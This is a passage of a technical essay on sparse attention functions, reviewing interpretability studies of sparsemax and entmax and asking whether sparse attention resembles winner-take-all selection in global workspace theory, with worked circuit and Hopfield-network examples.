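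Sparser attention doesn't always match human annotations better. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied the captioning network of Xu and colleagues, which spreads softmax weights over 196 regions of an image. Whenever the network named an object, they compared its weights with the box that human annotators had drawn around that object. The match was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 for 20 regions picked at random. Keeping only the 20 highest-weighted regions, all with equal weight, lowered the match to 0.43, perhaps because many objects cover more than 20 regions.

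### Attention over states that mix many words

Attention weights usually apply to hidden states, the vectors that earlier layers compute, rather than to the words themselves. Suppose a network reads the review "I did not enjoy it" from left to right and puts all its attention on "enjoy". The hidden state at "enjoy" already contains information about "not", so the classifier can correctly label the review negative. A person who sees only the highlighted word would guess positive. The word "not" still affects the answer, even though the state at "not" has a weight of zero.

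Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested how much this matters on three tasks. Two were classifying texts as positive or negative, one with IMDb reviews and the other with the shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The third was sorting newsgroup posts into two topics (20News). An encoder turned each text into one hidden state per word, and an attention layer averaged the states for the classifier. The encoder was either a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions or a transformer with two layers of one head each. The baseline models classified 79 to 91 per cent of the test texts correctly.

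To measure the mixing, Meister and colleagues computed how strongly a small change in each word's vector would change the size of a given hidden state. They rescaled these influences to add up to one and divided their entropy by its maximum, so 0 means that a single word determines the state and 1 means that all words matter equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. On IMDb, both encoders scored 0.72 with sparsemax. A 200-word review would get about that score if 45 words had equal influence and the rest had none, or if one word had 40 per cent of the influence and the other 199 shared the rest equally. In both cases, attention to one state draws on information from many words.

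They then compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. The gradient measures how much the output would respond to a small change in a word's vector, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They computed both measures for the words and for the hidden states, and used Kendall's rank correlation to test how well each agreed with the attention weights. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the gradient results.

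| Encoder and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

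Sparsemax weights are very good at showing which hidden states mattered, partly because a state with zero weight also has zero gradient. They have no such advantage in showing which input words mattered. Compared with softmax, the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based word importance fell on all three tasks with the transformer and on IMDb with the recurrent network, but rose clearly on SST with the recurrent network. When word importance was measured by leave-one-out, three of the six correlations rose and three fell, and none was above 0.35.

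Meister and colleagues also varied sparsity with sparsegen, whose weights become sparser as its parameter $\lambda$ rises. On IMDb, the link between attention and word importance weakened as $\lambda$ increased. They suggest that sparse attention may lead a network to spread information over more hidden states. A related experiment shows that a network can move information in this way. When they kept a trained recurrent network fixed and made its attention on IMDb as different as possible from the original, accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent, but a new network trained with equally different attention stayed at 90. However, the entropy they used to measure this mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons, which gives no sign that sparsity increases it.

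### A sign that doesn't match

One of the paper's findings can't be interpreted as printed because the text contradicts the table it cites. Meister and colleagues measured the entropy of the words' influence on the final output, which is low if a few words decide the answer. They report that this entropy increases as attention gets sparser. The table gives the correlation between $\lambda$ and this entropy for each encoder and task, and all six values are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. The paper defines $\lambda$ so that a larger value means sparser weights, so the negative correlations mean that the entropy fell as attention got sparser.

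Either the signs in the table are wrong, perhaps because it uses $\lambda$ in the reverse direction, or the text has the result backwards. If the table is right, sparsity did make the influence more concentrated. The correlation wouldn't show by how much, because a rank correlation measures only how consistently the entropy changes.

The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the sign of the trend. Meister and colleagues found high entropy in every setting, so it is safe to conclude that sparse attention did not identify a small set of important words in these models. It is unclear whether it moved them slightly towards or away from doing so. The decline on IMDb in the link between attention and word importance is a separate result.

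The gradient and leave-one-out measures of word importance may also be unreliable. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing either word may change nothing, so leave-one-out would rate both as unimportant. The two measures can also disagree. For the softmax transformer on IMDb, attention had a correlation of 0.67 with the gradient measure and 0.20 with leave-one-out. Meister and colleagues accept that neither measure shows for certain which words matter, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that attention is a bad explanation.

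### Can someone else predict the answer from the words?

Treviso and Martins (a co-inventor of sparsemax) reached a more favourable view with a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier makes a decision, an explainer passes on a few words from the text, and a "layperson" tries to guess the decision from those words alone. The score is the share of guesses that match the classifier's decision. In most of their experiments, the layperson was a simple linear model that ignores word order.

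With messages of the same length, this simple model matched the classifier more often on four of five datasets when the words came from sparsemax attention rather than softmax attention. The gains were 0.3 to 1.5 points on the three sentiment datasets and 4.2 points on the sentence pairs of SNLI. On news topics, sparsemax scored 1.7 points lower (95.9 per cent against 97.6). These comparisons are weak evidence, because the sparsemax and softmax models are different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. Some of the difference may come from one classifier being easier to imitate.

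They also had two annotators guess the labels of 200 texts from each of two datasets after seeing the chosen words in random order. For SNLI, the annotators also saw the whole second sentence.

| Words shown | IMDb, words | IMDb, % matched | SNLI, words | SNLI, % matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradients | 5 | 73.5 | 4 | 65.8 |
| Highest softmax weights | 5 | 89.3 | 4 | 72.0 |
| Highest sparsemax weights | 5 | 89.0 | 4 | 68.3 |
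| All with weight under sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 72.3 |
| All with weight under 1.5-entmax | 27.2 | 86.5 | 12.9 | 75.3 |

On IMDb, people did no better with sparse attention than with softmax, even though they saw more words. On SNLI they did better with 1.5-entmax, but its messages were three times as long as the softmax ones. When the messages had four words each, both sparse functions did worse than softmax. The best result on IMDb, 96.8 per cent with an average of 2.7 words, came from a separate explainer that Treviso and Martins trained together with the simple layperson model. The explainer used sparsemax to choose words, but its choices aren't the classifier's own attention. On SNLI the same method scored only 58.0 per cent with people.

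This test can succeed where Meister and colleagues' test fails because it doesn't measure whether the classifier relied on the words. The word "awful" helps anyone guess that a review is negative, whether or not the classifier's decision depended on it. Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction because the classifier can't use anything with zero weight. That is true of the hidden states, but their classifier is a recurrent network, so excluded words can still affect its answer through the hidden states of neighbouring words.

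### Attention over separate patches

Pandey and colleagues removed this problem by building a task where each attended item is exactly one input. They made mosaics of nine small photographs, one showing a car, a plane or a bird and the other eight drawn from seven other categories, such as dogs and ships. The model had to name the category of the one relevant photograph. A "focus" network scored each photograph separately, and a classifier received a weighted average of the photographs. Pandey and colleagues knew which photograph was relevant but didn't tell the model, so they could count how often the relevant one got the highest score.

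They ran the experiment twice, first averaging the raw pixels and then averaging features from the sixth layer of the focus network.

| Attention | Accuracy, pixels | Correct focus, pixels | Accuracy, features | Correct focus, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

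On pixels, sparsemax raised the share of mosaics with the correct focus by 11.7 points compared with softmax, with no loss of accuracy. The softmax model classified 95.0 per cent of the mosaics correctly but had the correct focus on only 79.8 per cent, so it must have classified at least 15 per cent correctly while giving its highest weight to the wrong picture. For sparsemax, that share is at least about 4 per cent. Hard attention also improved the focus, but it lowered accuracy by 3 points on pixels and by more than 20 on features.

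Sparsemax lost its advantage when the model averaged features. Mixing between inputs can't be the reason, because the focus network computes each set of features from a single picture. Pandey and colleagues suggest that averaging features works better than averaging pixels when the relevant and irrelevant pictures look alike. That would explain why softmax improved, but not why sparsemax got worse.

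Exact zeros don't seem to be essential either. Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of all the squares, so a position gets zero only if its score is exactly zero. On features, it gave weights above 1 per cent to 4.8 pictures on average, about as many as softmax, and still had the best focus. Penalizing spread-out weights in softmax made them sparser but didn't improve the focus. On a second dataset of artificial points, sparsemax did no better than softmax (77.1 per cent against 77.8). Hard attention gave the highest score to the right point in only 12 per cent of cases, about the same as picking one of nine at random. The paper also reports 97 per cent accuracy for that model, which is hard to reconcile with a classifier that reads only the top-scoring point.

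A model can answer correctly while attending to the wrong input, because training rewards only the answer. Suppose the focus network scores cars and planes above the background pictures but scores birds below them. Whenever the mosaic contains a bird, the classifier receives mostly background, and it can learn to answer "bird" when it does. Every answer is then correct, even though the attention is wrong for every bird. Pandey and colleagues found this pattern in a small model with three categories, which reached 100 per cent accuracy but focused correctly in about 67 per cent of cases. A strict winner-take-all rule would not prevent this, because it would select a background picture. Exact zeros do help with another failure, in which the weights stay nearly equal and a powerful classifier works out the answer from the blend.

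The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When each attended item comes from one input, a sparse weight at least identifies an input, although it may be the wrong one. But a text encoder's hidden states may each draw on the whole text, so a sparse weight on one of them identifies a position, not necessarily the words that shaped its vector.

### What a head does

Most work on sparse attention in transformers concerns the more modest question of what a particular head looks for. Correia and colleagues say that they study how heads behave and don't try to explain individual predictions. They compared translation models with softmax, 1.5-entmax and a learned $\alpha$ for each head, and the sparse models had slightly higher BLEU scores than softmax in seven of eight comparisons. The heads within a layer also differed more in where they attended in the sparse models,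 which suggests a clearer division of labour.

Sparse attention made one type of head easier to find. Translation models split rare words into pieces, and some heads in the first layer gather the pieces of a word. For each split word, Correia and colleagues measured the largest share of attention that any piece gave to the rest of the word. No softmax head averaged above 80 per cent, while the two best heads reached 83 and 86 per cent with 1.5-entmax and 89 and 90 per cent with a learned $\alpha$. When a word was not split, this type of head mostly attended to the word itself.

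Other roles were already clear under softmax. Heads that look at the previous word gave it a median weight of 93.5 per cent with softmax and 95.9 per cent with a learned $\alpha$. Another head connects question words such as "what" to the question mark at the end of the sentence, with 98.5 per cent of its weight under softmax and 99.5 per cent with a learned $\alpha$. That head learned an $\alpha$ of 1.05, which makes it almost as dense as softmax. Correia and colleagues think the low value helps the head pick out the noun phrase in sentences that are not questions.

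A head with a clear pattern isn't necessarily doing anything important. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) studied a transformer that summarizes news articles. Using sparsemax in the encoder set 97 per cent of its attention weights to zero, and the summaries were about as good as before. Using sparsemax everywhere roughly halved the model's score on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries. Keeping softmax in the decoder's top layer brought the main ROUGE score back to 38.5, compared with 38.8 for the model that used softmax throughout.

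The cause was a single head in the top layer, the copy head, whose weights the model also uses as probabilities for copying words from the article into the summary. Leaving only this head dense restored the score to 38.3. Baan and colleagues suspect that sparsemax interferes with the loss or with the handling of words outside the model's vocabulary. That would fit the trouble the usual loss has with sparse functions in output layers.

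The sparse heads looked more specialised, with stronger preferences for particular parts of speech and for names. They also seemed to matter more individually. In the sparse model, switching off any one of nine heads made a statistically significant difference to the summaries, while in the dense model only switching off the copy head did. But when Baan and colleagues trained the models to do without as many heads as possible, the sparse model could lose 43 of its 64 heads with little effect on its score, and the dense model only 34. The sparse model kept all eight heads of its top layer, which still used softmax, but only 13 of its 56 sparse heads.

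Most of the heads that had specialised in grammar or meaning were removed, and the remaining heads mainly attended to fixed relative positions, such as the previous word. The most grammatically specialised head left in the encoder attended almost only to the word "the". Sparsity had made it easier to see what each head attended to, but the model could do without the heads with the most meaningful patterns, which could not be told from the patterns alone.

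### Tracing circuits through sparse layers

Newer work makes attention sparse throughout an existing model so that researchers can trace how information moves between layers. They look for circuits, which are small sets of heads and other components that account for most of what a model does on a task. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo to remove as many attention connections as possible without making the models worse at predicting text.

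They kept softmax and put a gate on each connection between a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the layer draws it at random:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $w_{ij}$ the ordinary softmax weight. A dot product of 2 opens the gate with probability 0.88, and a dot product of −1 opens it with probability 0.27. Training uses Gumbel-softmax to get a gradient through the random choice. It minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the prediction loss stays below a target. A multiplier on the loss falls while the model meets the target, which strengthens the pressure to close gates, and rises when the model misses it.

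Here each gate can zero its connection based only on its own query and key, so the connections do not compete. A query can therefore attend to nothing, which sparsemax and top-k attention never allow. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its connections open, at most about nine per head in a 64-token text, so most queries in a typical head attend to nothing. OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

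Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits by replacing the activity of individual components with their activity on a slightly altered prompt and measuring how much the answer changed. On a task of repeating a sequence of letters, they needed 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, but only 9 for the sparse version's. Across several such tasks on both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals'.

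They also broke GPT-2's internal vectors down into features, which are directions that tend to represent recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influence one another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. The analysis could skip closed gates because they contribute nothing, which cut the computing time for each prompt from several hours to several minutes.

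This approach also addresses the problem that Meister and colleagues raised. The vectors in a sparsified transformer still mix information from many positions, but they do so through a few known connections that one can trace back towards the words. This tracing isn't possible when only one attention layer is sparse and the encoder below it has already mixed everything. In a small model that Draye and colleagues trained to add two-digit numbers, the path was short enough to read directly. The first layer attended to the digits it had to add, and the next attended to the carried digit only when there was one. The dense version of the model was equally accurate, but its attention was spread over all the positions.

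The circuits come from the sparsified model, though, which may work differently from the original. The two models have a similar loss, so they predict text about equally well, and an extra training term kept their predictions close, but two networks can make the same predictions through different computations. The tasks were also simple, and the feature analysis covered only ten examples on GPT-2. Draye and colleagues recommend against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of this kind of training and the need to fine-tune an already trained model as its drawback. According to the review, a related method that makes the model's parameters sparse instead of its attention produces much smaller circuits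 but is unstable in training and hard to scale.

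## Is a sparse weight vector the kind of winner-take-all that workspace theory describes?

A sparse weight vector only partly matches the winner-take-all selection that workspace theory describes. Sparsemax and entmax can exclude losing positions completely for a single query, as selection for a workspace does. But in the neuronal version of the theory, a content also enters the workspace abruptly and stays there after its trigger has gone. Under sparsemax and entmax, a position's weight rises gradually from zero as its score increases. Top-k and hard attention switch abruptly, but all four methods compute their weights afresh from the current scores, so nothing holds a winner in place.

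### What selection for a workspace involves

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, contents in Baars's *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988) compete both to enter the workspace and to stay there. A signal can grow stronger when several modules support it, but to secure a place, the content must also get positive feedback from the modules that receive it. This would explain why a repeated stimulus fades from awareness, because the receiving modules stop supporting it once it carries no new information.

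Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe how neurons might produce winner-take-all selection. Active workspace neurons send signals down to boost the currently active specialised processor, whose own signals help keep the workspace neurons active. This loop takes a minimum time to form. Once it has formed, one subset of workspace neurons suddenly activates and amplifies itself, while inhibition silences the rest. This event is called ignition, and *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) includes exclusivity in its definition. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* explains that the inhibition prevents several ignitions from occurring at once.

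In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues put the theory more abstractly, as four conditions for judging AI systems. Butlin, Long and two co-authors restate the conditions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses to a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Three of the conditions cover the basic picture of parallel modules, a workspace of limited capacity, and broadcast. The fourth is that what enters the workspace next depends on what it currently holds, which lets the workspace steer the modules through a complex task.

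These descriptions yield five tests for a selection mechanism.

- Exclusion: candidates that lose contribute nothing to the workspace's content.
- All-or-none entry: as a candidate gets stronger, it goes from absent to present with no stable state in between.
- A sustained winner: the winner stays for a while after the input that brought it in has weakened or ended.
- A shared contest: one competition settles which content the whole system works with.
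- Broadcast: every module can use the winning content.

Exclusion, a shared contest and broadcast follow from the basic picture of one small workspace connected to many modules. All-or-none entry comes from the neuronal version of the theory, and none of the four conditions requires it. Both Baars and the neuronal version support a sustained winner, which is close to the condition that the workspace's current state influences what enters next. These tests are only one reading of the theory. Kanai (2026) points out in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* that the theory gives no formal criterion for identifying the mechanism behind conscious access.

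A single weight vector is not enough to determine whether the contest is shared or whether the winner is broadcast, because both depend on the rest of the model. Exclusion, all-or-none entry and a sustained winner can all be tested on a single query.

### One content at a time, or a few?

Supporters of the theory agree that the workspace is small but differ over how small. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) summarises Baars's model as allowing only one coalition of processors to send its outputs to the workspace at a time. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and colleagues likewise describe a bottleneck that can attend to one representation at a time. As evidence, they cite the delay, sometimes of hundreds of milliseconds, before people busy with one thing perceive another. Yet they also compare the workspace's capacity with that of human working memory, which most estimates put at 3 or 4 items.

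Mashour and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two numbers. Working memory may hold several items, but only the one in the focus of attention is conscious and uses the workspace. In their account, the brain keeps the others in weaker firing, or in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, and they stay unconscious until it reactivates them. The workspace would therefore hold one item at a time. Baars and Franklin describe the limit more loosely. They assume that a workspace has "focal contents", in the plural, and can integrate many competing and cooperating networks. Butlin and Long's conditions specify only a limited capacity.

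Kanai's measure is higher for a workspace with several independent modes, or routes by which activity can enter, change and leave, and lower for one with a "single repeated bottleneck". A workspace with many routes could still use them one content at a time, so the measure doesn't necessarily favour several contents.

A single winner can also be large. In the simulations of *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, ignition activates neurons in many cortical areas that all code for one coherent object, and these neurons jointly inhibit those that code for competing objects. So a sparsemax query with two positions in its support doesn't necessarily break the rule of one content. The positions could belong to one winning coalition if they hold two pieces of the same word, but if they hold rival candidates for what "it" refers to, the output blends contents that the theory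 would keep apart. Sparsemax treats both cases the same way because it computes the weights from the scores alone, without information about whether the positions fit together.

### How good is the evidence for all-or-none entry?

Many experiments compare trials on which people notice a stimulus with trials on which they miss the same stimulus. Mashour and colleagues report that brain activity in the two cases diverges suddenly, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, with strong extra activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex when people notice it. This happens with both sights and sounds, whether the experimenter masks the stimulus, weakens it or distracts the participant.

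In a 2018 experiment that Mashour and colleagues describe, monkeys reported with an eye movement whether they had seen a faint stimulus. Both seen and missed stimuli activated the visual areas V1 and V4, and some missed stimuli did so strongly. Only stimuli that the monkeys reported seeing produced strong, lasting activity in the frontal cortex. The same kind of activity appeared when a monkey reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so it tracked the monkey's report more closely than it tracked the actual stimulus. Dehaene and colleagues add that responses to a stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness can fall into two separate groups across trials.

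The late burst may not be conscious access itself. An earlier wave, which peaks around 260 milliseconds, also differs between seen and unseen stimuli. When people report having seen stimuli that are irrelevant to the task, only the earlier wave remains. The late burst may therefore reflect what people do with a stimulus after seeing it, such as deciding how to respond. Mashour and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved and note that the irrelevant stimuli may have been visible but not attended.

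In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the neuronal workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories had helped design it. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at images for different lengths of time. Workspace supporters had predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, because the content of awareness changes at that moment, but the researchers generally didn't find one. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people were seeing, but less than the workspace theory predicted. The results also went against key predictions of integrated information theory.

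Those images were all clearly visible, so the study didn't test whether a stimulus at the threshold of visibility enters the workspace abruptly. Its results count more against the idea that ignition accompanies every change of content. All-or-none entry is a fair test of whether a mechanism resembles the neuronal theory. There is good evidence for a sudden split between seen and unseen stimuli, but it remains in doubt whether the split marks the moment of access.

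### Three tests on one query

Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention all pass the exclusion test for a single query, because a position outside the support adds nothing to the output. Softmax fails it at any temperature above zero.

In workspace theory, contents that lose the competition are shut out of the workspace but keep influencing behaviour through their own modules. Dehaene and Naccache stress that unconscious processing continues without the workspace. For example, a word shown too briefly for people to notice can still speed up their response to a related word. By contrast, a position that gets zero weight from a query has no influence through that query, although other queries may still read it.

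Sparsemax does worse on all-or-none entry. In the running example, with scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, raising position 2's score to 1.9 gives the top two positions weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and 1.5-entmax gives them 0.535 and 0.465. Binocular rivalry doesn't produce a lasting blend like this. The winners' unequal weights don't matter for this test, because Dehaene and colleagues require only that a content's presence in the workspace be all-or-none, and allow its intensity to vary once it is there. The problem is that a position can enter with almost no weight. With the original scores, raising position 3's to 1.26, just above the cut-off, gives it a weight of about 0.007, which it could keep indefinitely.

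Top-k and hard attention switch winners abruptly, and with k = 1 there is no in-between state except an exact tie. With a larger k, the winners share the weight, so a top-8 query that selects eight rival contents still blends them, even though contents enter and leave the top eight abruptly.

Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention always select at least one position, however low its score, whereas the gates that Draye and colleagues added to existing models can reject every candidate. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists a minimum duration and intensity among workspace theory's conditions for conscious access, so a faint stimulus may not reach consciousness even when it has no rival.

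None of these methods sustains a winner, because the weights depend only on the current scores. If two positions score 2.01 and 1.99 for one query and the order reverses for the next, hard attention switches from one position to the other. Neurons, by contrast, can sustain their activity. Dehaene and Naccache cite recordings from face-selective cells in monkeys, which fired for about 50 milliseconds when a very short view of a face was followed by a mask. Without the mask, they fired for up to 350 milliseconds, far longer than the face was shown.

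### A circuit that computes sparsemax

Sparsemax is also the resting state of a simple circuit, and that circuit lacks persistence too. The limitation therefore doesn't arise just because sparsemax is a formula instead of a process in time.

Give each candidate a unit that receives its score $z_i$ as input, and let all the units receive the same amount of inhibition, $\tau$. A unit's activity can't be negative, so

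$$x_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0).$$

Now let the inhibition respond to the total activity. It rises while the total exceeds one and falls while the total is below one:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = \eta\Big(\sum_i x_i - 1\Big),$$

where $\eta > 0$ sets the speed. The circuit comes to rest when the total is exactly one. At that point the activities are $\max(z_i - \tau, 0)$ with $\tau$ set so that they sum to one, which is the definition of the sparsemax weights. The threshold that a program finds by sorting is, in this circuit, the level at which shared inhibition settles.

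The table follows the running example from $\tau = 0$. At each step, the inhibition rises by a quarter of the amount by which the total exceeds one.

| Step | Inhibition | Activities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25, 0.75, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.875, 0.375, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Rest | 1.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 |

Position 3 starts out active and drops out as the strong candidates drive up the inhibition. This resembles the competition in the theory, where one group of neurons suppresses another. Softmax is the resting state of the same circuit if each unit's activity is instead $e^{z_i - \tau}$, which never reaches zero however strong the inhibition. Exclusion therefore requires units that can switch off as well as shared inhibition.

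For fixed scores, the circuit always settles into the same state, whatever it was doing before. Its total activity falls steadily from arbitrarily high values to zero as $\tau$ rises, so it equals one at exactly one value of $\tau$. Inhibition rises below that value and falls above it. The circuit therefore lacks hysteresis, the dependence of a system's state on its history as well as its present input. Without hysteresis, sparsemax can't let a content hold its place against a slightly stronger newcomer. The same argument covers entmax for every $\alpha$, because its total also falls steadily as the threshold rises.

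### What self-excitation adds

In Dehaene and Naccache's account, active neurons receive a boost from the loop that they are part of. The simplest way to put this into the circuit is to add to each candidate's score a multiple $s$ of its own latest activity, let the inhibition settle, and repeat:

$$x \leftarrow \text{sparsemax}(z + s\,x).$$

With $s = 0$ this is sparsemax. With $s$ between 0 and 1, a unit at rest satisfies $x_i = z_i + s x_i - \tau$, so $x_i = (z_i - \tau)/(1-s)$, and the circuit settles on $\mathrm{sparsemax}(z/(1-s))$. This is the sparsegen function of Laha and colleagues, with $s$ in place of their parameter $\lambda$. Weak self-excitation therefore makes the outcome sparser, but it still depends only on the current scores.

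Things change when $s$ exceeds 1. Suppose position 1 has all the activity. Its boosted score is $z_1 + s$, and it keeps everything as long as this exceeds every other score by at least 1, so for each rival score $z_2$ it needs

$$z_1 - z_2 \ \ge\ 1 - s.$$

With $s = 1.5$, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the winner can keep its place even when its score is up to 0.5 below the rival's. The next table gives position 2's final weight as that position's score rises and then falls, with position 1's score fixed at 2.

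| Score of position 2 | $s = 0$, rising or falling | $s = 1.5$, rising | $s = 1.5$, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Without self-excitation, position 2 gets the same weight at a given score whether the score is rising or falling. With it, the weight is always 0 or 1, and for scores between 1.5 and 2.5 the earlier winner keeps all the weight. If all the scores then fall to zero, the self-exciting circuit keeps the same weights, while plain sparsemax returns to equal weights. Adding self-excitation therefore produces both all-or-none entry and a sustained winner.

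It still can't leave the workspace empty, because the total is always one. Setting a minimum for the inhibition $\tau$ fixes this. With a single candidate, $s = 1.5$ and $\tau$ never below 0.25, a score of 0.2 produces no activity. A score of 0.3 produces activity of 0.05, then 0.125, 0.24, 0.41, 0.66 and, at the sixth update, 1, where rising inhibition stops the growth. If the input ends after four updates, the activity falls to zero, but if it ends after five, the activity still climbs to 1 and stays there.

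That is a crude version of what Dehaene and Naccache showed with a small simulated network. Activity passes along a chain of processors, one of which also exchanges signals with a distant workspace network. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain but barely activates the workspace, while a slightly longer one sets off lasting activity in both. They also added random noise, so the same short burst affected the workspace differently from trial to trial, much as people who see a masked word sometimes report a glimpse and sometimes nothing. They present the network only as an aid to intuition. Both versions need activity that feeds back strongly enough to overcome its own decay, and sparsemax has the inhibition of such a circuit but not this feedback.

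### Sparse Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, does have feedback. It stores a set of patterns and, given a noisy or partial version of one, updates its state repeatedly until it settles, ideally on the complete pattern. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that a modern form of this network performs softmax attention at each update, with the state as the query and the stored patterns as both the keys and the values. Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax in 2023, and Saul Santos, Vlad Niculae and colleagues extended the approach to entmax in 2024.

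With stored patterns $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and a state $q$, one update of the sparse version is

$$p = \text{sparsemax}\big(\beta\, m_1 \cdot q,\ \dots,\ \beta\, m_n \cdot q\big), \qquad q \leftarrow \sum_i p_i\, m_i .$$

The number $\beta$ scales the scores. The network feeds its output back in as the next query, whereas an attention layer passes it on.

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the starting state is (0.6, 0.4) and $\beta = 2$. The scores are 1.2 and 0.8, so sparsemax gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the new state is (0.7, 0.3). The next update gives (0.9, 0.1), and the third gives (1, 0), where the state remains. Sparsemax therefore still splits the weight between the two patterns after one update, and needs three to select a single winner. With the same $\beta$, softmax moves the first entry from 0.6 to 0.599, 0.597 and 0.596, drifting towards an even blend. At a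 higher $\beta$, softmax also favours one pattern, but the state settles near that pattern and never exactly on it.

The margin rule for sparsemax gives the condition for a stored pattern to hold itself in place. When the state equals pattern $m_i$, that pattern must outscore every other by at least 1:

$$\beta\,(m_i \cdot m_i - m_i \cdot m_j) \ \ge\ 1 \quad \text{for all } j \ne i .$$

If the stored patterns are orthogonal and have length one, as in the example, the scores are $\beta$ times the previous weights, so the update is $p \leftarrow \text{sparsemax}(\beta p)$. This is the self-exciting circuit with no outside input and with $\beta$ in place of $s$. When patterns overlap, each one also excites those that resemble it. A sparse Hopfield network therefore passes the exclusion test and can sustain a winner once it has settled. Of the mechanisms built from sparse attention, it comes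 closest to the selection the theory describes.

It still falls short of ignition, because the network in the example has no threshold separating cues that fade from cues that take over. With $\beta = 2$, every update doubles the stronger pattern's lead, so even a lead of 0.001 is enough for it to win outright after ten updates. With $\beta$ below 1, every lead shrinks, however large. Ignition requires a single network in which a weak stimulus fades and a slightly stronger one takes over, as happens in the circuit with a floor under its inhibition.

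In this basic form of Hopfield network, the input only sets the starting state, so once the network has settled, a new and much stronger candidate has no effect until someone supplies a fresh query. Workspace states, by contrast, are temporary. Dehaene and Naccache describe self-sustained states that follow one another in a constant stream, influenced by processors that encode the person's situation, goals and rewards. A Hopfield state lasts because it matches a stored pattern, whereas a content in Baars's workspace lasts because the modules that receive it respond to it.

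Ordinary transformers don't repeat the update until it converges. Each layer performs one step with its own learned matrices and adds the result to the residual stream, so the output isn't the next query for the same stored patterns. Dehaene and colleagues count the near-absence of self-driven recurrent activity among the main differences between transformers and the brain. They allow that successive layers might stand in for successive moments in time, and that a model generating text feeds its own output back in, one token at a time. But even if a sparse transformer repeated each layer's update until it converged, each query would converge separately, and two queries in the same layer could select different positions.

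## Does a zero weight for one query keep a content out of the rest of the model?

It does not, because a zero weight only stops one query, in one head of one layer, from reading one position. Other queries can still read that position, and later layers can bring its content back to the token whose query gave it zero weight. The zero-weighted position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, whatever weights it gets. To keep a content out of the rest of the model, nearly all queries would have to give it zero weight, and nothing in sparsemax, entmax, top-k or hard attention ensures that they do.

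### Counting the contests in one layer

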